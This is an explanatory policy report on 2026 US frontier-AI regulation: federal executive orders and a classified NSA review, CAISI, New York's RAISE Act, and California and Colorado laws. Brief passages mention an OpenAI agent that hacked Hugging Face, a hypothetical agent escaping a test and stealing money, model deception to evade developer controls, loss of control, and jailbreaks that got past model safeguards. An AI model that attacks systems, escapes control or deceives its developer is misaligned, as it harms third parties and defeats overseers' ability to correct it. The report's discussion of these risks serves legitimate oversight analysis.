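The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, sought to preempt or penalise burdensome state rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal law that would override state laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

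The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. The White House's later *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarizes it, mentioning topics such as protecting children, supporting creators and defending free speech, but not the testing of frontier models.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress or the courts can do that, and Congress has not passed the law the White House wants. States have therefore kept regulating AI. California and New York have laws for frontier developers, and Colorado has replaced its general law on AI risks.

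### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety test results for frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry groups threatened to challenge the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to the presidency, according to the news site NOTUS.

Voluntary testing survived. The US AI Safety Institute, a small unit within NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It then carried out its first joint evaluation with the UK's institute, on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development. They also tried to get past its safeguards, and publicly known tricks worked in most cases. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model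 together a month later.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, so a voluntary test can make a product safer if the developer wants to know about its faults.

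Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Meta had not joined the voluntary review by late June, when the White House pressed it to do so (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

CAISI's official name changed again after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) describes in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

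### The draft that Trump dropped

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The company gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big tech companies and banks, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Early access lets partners repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. The administration built its new testing process around the same idea.

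Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony because he worried the order could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reports. The draft gave the government 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order he signed privately on 2 June allows 30 days.

The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day review as mandatory, but The Washington Times (2026) reports that the draft presented it as voluntary. If The Washington Times is right, Trump shortened the review but did not remove a legal duty.

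### How Section 3 works

The full text of Executive Order 14409 is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack, and choose a threshold.
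2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select these partners, who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

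Under the order, the 30 days run up to the model's release to partners, although many news reports describe them as running up to public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gives the government the model on 30 September also stays within the terms.

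The last part of Section 3 states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The law journal Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress.

A developer can refuse to take part in the testing without breaking any rule. It could also take part, learn that its model is very good at hacking, and release it anyway. The order provides for no fine, and Section 3 gives officials no power to stop the release.

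### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework on time at the start of August. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then discussed it with a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia, but announced no agreements (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

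The White House did not publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and an official told Axios that the administration had no obligation to share unclassified material with everyone. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

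Developers have reason to want answers early, because a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell when planning a launch whether officials will want a month to test the model first.

### Voluntary on paper

Officials have stopped one release and delayed another since Trump signed the order, though they did neither through the framework.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. In practice the public lost access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that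 the decision was arbitrary. It apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold.

Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, so the delay was about twelve days.

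The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, calls this a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. It argues that no developer will lightly refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that he had wanted an open launch. But both episodes came before the agencies had finished the framework, so they are better evidence of how the administration uses its other powers than of how the NSA's process works.

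The administration then went back to asking companies for promises. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Its main commitments are that each company will set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that they work, and have a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies were already doing some of this.

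Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor what the companies did.

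### Has the White House restricted CAISI?

CAISI is the obvious body to check such promises, but it has lost two directors this year. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026)). The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

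The most serious report is that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Other evidence supports it. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator with no obvious reason to embarrass the White House, publicly asked for CAISI to resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that publication had stopped.

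The halt was probably not total. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. CAISI may therefore have still been free to publish some assessments of foreign models, which would also suit its task of comparing American and Chinese AI. A halt does the most damage when it covers American models, because Americans use them far more. Budd argues in his letter that open findings help future researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

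A separate claim comes from two anonymous former officials, who said that officials asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political staff could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and influence.

The June order had already moved the most important work elsewhere. It doesn't mention CAISI, and Section 3 gives NIST's director only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department.

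### One agency, one kind of risk

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, objects to the NSA's double role. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The NSA's director must consult other officials, but they all work for the government. The NSA also hacks foreign networks, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to want early access to a model that is good at hacking.

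Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but it would be a cheap way to find errors without making the tests public.

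It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, because developers who saw them could train their models to do well or badly on them. But that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who may become a trusted partner or how officials must protect a company's model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will see neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants early access to only one political party. Even China publishes its sample sizes and pass marks for chatbots, but not its officials' test results.

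The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires its signatories to examine both dangers. CAISI can test for biological risks, but only if the developer agrees, and it now publishes little. The order's focus on hacking has some justification, because Mythos had made that danger urgent and the NSA knows more about hacking than about biology.

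The administration's main argument is speed. The order opens with a promise not to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". AI companies had argued that compulsory tests would slow them down and help Chinese firms, which they said faced no equivalent requirements. That last claim is only partly true. Chinese officials normally test public chatbots before launch, but mostly for prohibited content, and no comparable hacking test is known.

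The James Madison Institute, which favours light regulation, adds that a compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. It prefers voluntary testing by CAISI a few weeks before release, which needs no new law.

The speed argument supports a short review with a fixed end, but not the way the administration has behaved. A twelve-day delay probably did OpenAI little harm, but a sudden ban on a product already in use disrupts every customer who relies on it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI could themselves slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Companies could plan around a published procedure with a deadline much more easily than around a phone call from federal officials.

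### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Another Transformer article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the law the White House wants, none would override stricter state rules.

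Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The June order rules out this kind of licensing, but a statute would provide the legal authority that the president lacked.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see a model while its developer was still training and testing it, which is the stage when both the OpenAI and the Anthropic hacking incidents happened. The act would also make developers liable when a model harms third parties through actions nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

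Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety, according to Duball, and Congress is at an impasse. But the September accord says it "may make sense" to turn its commitments into law over time.

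## California and New York: duties for frontier developers and independent verifiers

California and New York have each passed a law for frontier developers, and California has also begun to regulate the outside bodies that check AI models. California's law for developers, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not overridden either law, despite pressure from the White House.

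SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to propose another approach, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis.

### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) count towards the total. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning is over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. South Korea uses almost the same figure but adds two conditions.

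Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but had only $300 million in revenue is not large, however capable its models are. It must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't need a safety framework, and the law's penalty clause doesn't apply to it.

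The law deals only with catastrophic risk, so a biased hiring tool is outside its scope. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
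- a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Under the second item, an attack on hospital computers seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directs the model step by step, because people are supervising the model. The EU's Code of Practice makes no such exception.

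### A safety framework without a required level of safety

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally.

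SB 53 doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers test how well their models can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards before releasing a model that scores above 20%, while Developer B's threshold is 60%. If both release models that score 40% and add no extra safeguards, only Developer A has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous.

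Developer A could also have raised its limit to 60% first. The law allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the public might not learn of it until after the release.

These rules give companies a reason to promise little and word their promises vaguely. They still improve on a voluntary framework, because a developer that makes a clear promise and quietly breaks it can now face a penalty. The EU also lets developers choose their own limits, but the AI Office can require changes if it finds a developer's measures inadequate. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can mostly check only whether a company published what it had to, told the truth and kept its promises.

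### Release reports and incidents

A large developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently say so and still comply. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU's Model Report contains more, but it goes to officials, and the public may never see it.

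SB 53 also covers models that a company never releases, while the EU's AI Act is unclear on this point. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

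Developers have to report few kinds of incident. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent escaped from a test and stole $200 million without hurting anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in that way. It is similarly unclear whether the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face would qualify, since it attacked computers and not people.

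### Whistleblowers and penalties

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its own framework, so SB 53 protects employees who report problems. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows in court that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

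Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

The new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

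SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3%. SB 53 does not let officials stop a release or withdraw a model. A large developer could easily lose more money from bad publicity, or from a lawsuit that uses its own published promises against it, than from the penalty.

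### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

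The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its disclosure duties nearly word for word, so Developer A and Developer B are in the same position as under SB 53. BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation, summarises the penalties and fees. The main differences are these.

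| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Internal-use summaries on a different schedule | Developer sets the schedule | State office must agree to it |
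| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers file disclosure statements and help pay for oversight |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's original bill covered only models that passed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million in training compute. The final version drops the cost test and follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

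The broad power of New York's Department of Financial Services to write rules could be the most important difference. The department could, for example, specify how much detail a framework needs without waiting for a new law. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a much smaller power, to accept federal incident reporting in place of its own.

New York has had little time to prepare. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). In November, Attorney General Letitia James set up an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act. The oversight office has also opened registration for large developers, which must sign up by 1 January (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026).

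### How California will designate verifiers

Neither state requires an outside body to check a frontier developer's work. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had said the 2030 date was meant to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, is meant to build up that industry first. The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods for doing so. Singapore also accredits AI testers.

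California's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme:

1. The agency publishes application requirements and criteria. It first consults working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An applicant sends in its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use.
3. The agency considers whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses.
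4. A designated verifier reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance or funding.
5. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example because of a misleading application, a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

The agency must have its requirements, procedures and criteria ready by 1 January 2028. The final text sets no date for certifying the verifiers, although *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on the website of the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, describes 1 January 2028 as the deadline for that. The text also doesn't specifically provide for testing before release, and the criteria refer to a system or model "in operation".

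### What a developer gains by using one

SB 813 does not require companies to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a developer can show the court that an audit of its model followed a recognised standard. That evidence is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can still lose.

The other benefits are commercial. A bank choosing between two models may trust the one that a state-recognised verifier has examined. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that companies looking for an outside assessor will have a better idea of their options. She expects the law to be a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. OpenAI called the law a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments.

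Many descriptions of SB 813 overstate what it does because they rely on earlier drafts. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still describes a commission that is no longer in the bill text below it. Those earlier drafts appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

| | Early draft | Draft of June 2026 | Final law |
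|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees verifiers | Attorney general | New standards commission within a state agency | Government Operations Agency |
| What verifiers apply | Their own approved plans for reducing risk | Advanced safety standards from the commission | Methods they propose, which the agency reviews |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care | No special protection | Audit counts as evidence |

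The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to the commission, arguing that no seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The objection is fair, and working groups are a better way to gather that expertise. But the final law doesn't require the agency to write its own safety standard, so two verifiers could use different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model.

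Under the early draft, a person injured by a model would have had to rebut a presumption of reasonable care, based on a certificate that the developer had probably paid for. Dropping that presumption made the final law fairer to injured people, but it also gave developers much less reason to volunteer for scrutiny.

### A registry for AI auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day as SB 813. AB 1405 applies to "covered" audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without joining a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the text.

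A registered auditor may not check its own work or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company on the matter under review. People conducting an audit may not negotiate for a job with that company until they have finished, but the final law lets them take one immediately afterwards. A previous draft would have made them wait 12 months.

Each audit report must explain the results, suggest fixes where appropriate and list any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules on reporting and independence instead.

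AB 1405 may not cover some tests of frontier models. For example, if a developer hires a verifier to measure a model's hacking skills and no state law requires the test, the work may not count as an audit under AB 1405. The verifier would then have to meet SB 813's broader independence criteria, but not AB 1405's specific rules about jobs and reports.

### Who pays and who grants access

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided for free, according to the same item on McNerney's website. The model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

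This shows how much an outside investigator can depend on the company under investigation, not that METR was lenient. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to find $400,000 elsewhere or do less. Money alone would not have bought access to the unreleased research model involved in the attack. Using a related model for the analysis is also risky because it could share the faults the investigator is looking for.

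SB 813 only partly addresses how verifiers are funded. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. A gift like OpenAI's seems to be allowed if it has no such condition, though the agency could decide that a verifier relying on gifts is not independent enough.

The law gives verifiers no right to see a model, its logs or its safety tests. If a developer withholds its logs in a covered audit, AB 1405 requires the auditor to record the gap, but the report goes to the developer and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

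Other proposals go further. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits and gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need. As of the July committee analysis, the governor had signalled he would sign it. In June, Anthropic proposed that evaluators should have access to a developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and publish their own reviews. It also suggested funding evaluators with government money or a shared fund so they don't depend on any one developer.

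### Could verifiers compete to be lenient?

A company that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lenient one. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from each of five developers. If it finds serious faults at one of them and that developer hires a rival the next year, the first verifier loses a fifth of its income, even though no payment depended on its findings. The rival learns that lenient reports attract customers.

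California's laws partly guard against this. The agency examines a verifier's methods before designating it and can end the designation if the verifier fails to follow appropriate standards. AB 1405 bars an auditor's managers from punishing staff who report that the auditor has broken the rules, and it requires auditors to keep their evidence for at least ten years. An auditor that ignores an obvious danger therefore risks losing its business.

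But these safeguards work best against gross misconduct. A verifier that asks slightly easier questions than its rivals breaks no clear rule, and the agency would have trouble noticing. The annual report that SB 813 requires covers methods, governance and funding, but not how many models the verifier examined or how many had serious faults. Publishing those numbers would be an easy improvement, although a low failure rate could mean either that the verifier was lenient or that its clients were unusually careful.

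The fear that verifiers will compete by being lenient is somewhat premature while verification is voluntary. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can choose not to hire a verifier. Developers that do volunteer may want a demanding test, since an easy one would do little to persuade a sceptical customer. If the state made verification compulsory, reluctant developers would look for the most lenient verifier.

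### The governor's order and the November proposals

Newsom moved towards compulsory verification nine days after signing SB 813. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months early. It also brings the opening of the auditor registry forward by more than a year, to 1 December 2027, though the ban on unregistered auditors still starts in 2029.

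The order asked the agency for advice on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having them check companies' safety frameworks and risk reports
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover recent losses of control

The kill switch revives an idea from the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). It could work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it would do little about one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

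The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. Under them, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Officials could order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. They could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

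These proposals would fill the largest gap in SB 53, because Developer A and Developer B would have to meet the same minimum standard. But only new legislation can give developers these duties, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If his successor and the legislature make verification compulsory, they should also stop developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers. The state could collect a fee from each large developer and assign the verifier itself.

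## Colorado: a general risk law repealed and replaced

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but it replaced that law without enforcing it. The original would have required companies that used AI in important decisions about people to assess it for bias. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to tell people when a tool contributed to a bad outcome and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision.

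### The 2024 law

The Colorado AI Act, formally the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was the closest American counterpart to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It covered AI used in "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job or a loan. According to the National Law Review, developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race.

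The word "impact" matters because bias is often unintended. The 10-point gap between ethnic groups in the EU credit-scoring example could have counted as discrimination under the Colorado law, although nobody intended it. "Reasonable care" has no fixed threshold, but a bank that had never compared the two groups would have struggled to show that it had taken such care.

The Act also required companies to adopt a risk management policy, carry out impact assessments and report algorithmic discrimination, as Mondaq explains. As DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes, a company had a defence if it found and fixed the violation itself and showed that it followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's. This defence gave companies a reason to test their tools, because without it, any bias they found might only serve as evidence in a lawsuit against them.

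### Delay, a lawsuit and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Companies complained that it was complex and burdensome. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session, so lawmakers met again that August and delayed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. A working group convened by Polis then drafted a replacement, which Mondaq compares to the rules on automated decisions in privacy laws rather than to the EU's AI Act.

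In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the 2024 law. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

The repeal only takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old duties seem to have formally started on 30 June, but the court's order has kept the state from enforcing them. The case was still ongoing on 8 October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

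Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law too. That now looks less likely, because xAI challenged the old text and the new one drops the most demanding duties. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

### What survived

Accounts of the new law disagree about how much of the old one it keeps, but the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of reasonable care, risk management programme or impact assessment. The law firm Davis Polk reads it the same way.

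The new law deals with results one person at a time and doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups, so it is a retreat as a way of preventing bias. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore only partly right in presenting the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world results.

### Which tools the new law covers

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" and doesn't use the term "high-risk". The technology it covers processes personal data and produces output, such as a score or a ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. A simple statistical formula can qualify. The law excludes calculators, spam filters and spreadsheets without machine learning. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid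 using it for them.

The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The law exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and most of its duties don't apply to Colorado health-care providers covered by federal health privacy law, except when they act as employers. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with this one in their insurance business.

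Colorado does not exempt small companies, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that non-profits must also comply. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only to tools that decide without real human involvement.

In Colorado, a tool can be covered even if a person makes the final decision. Its output has to "materially influence" the decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a negligible factor. Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose Department of Law is writing the detailed rules, has had to work out what "negligible" means.

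In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two tests for whether a tool's output is negligible. Under the broader test, the output is negligible only if its effect is trivial. The narrower test lets a company argue that the output was negligible because other information played a significantly larger role. The October draft adopted the narrower test, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation.

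If a loan officer sees that the tool recommends rejection and then rejects the applicant, the October draft presumes that the tool influenced the decision. The bank can rebut this by showing, for example, that the officer independently studied substantial other evidence. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and applies even when a trained officer would have made the same decision alone. But the bank, unlike the applicant, has the records to prove that.

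The narrower test brings Colorado closer to South Korea, where real human review can take a tool out of the high-impact category. It also has the same weakness, since applicants may never learn that the bank used a tool if the bank decides that its officers' work makes the tool's role negligible.

### A rejected loan applicant under the new law

The developer of a credit-scoring tool must tell the bank the tool's purpose, its known harmful uses, the categories of data used to train it, and its known limitations and risks. It must also explain how to monitor the tool and review its output, and tell the bank about important updates. Both companies must keep records for three years.

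The word "known" weakens the duty to disclose risks. A developer that tests its tool on two groups of borrowers and finds a 10-point gap has a known risk to disclose, but if it had never run the test, it could honestly say that it knew of none. In August the department asked whether its rules should make developers disclose their tests or admit that they did none, but its draft at the time contained no such requirement.

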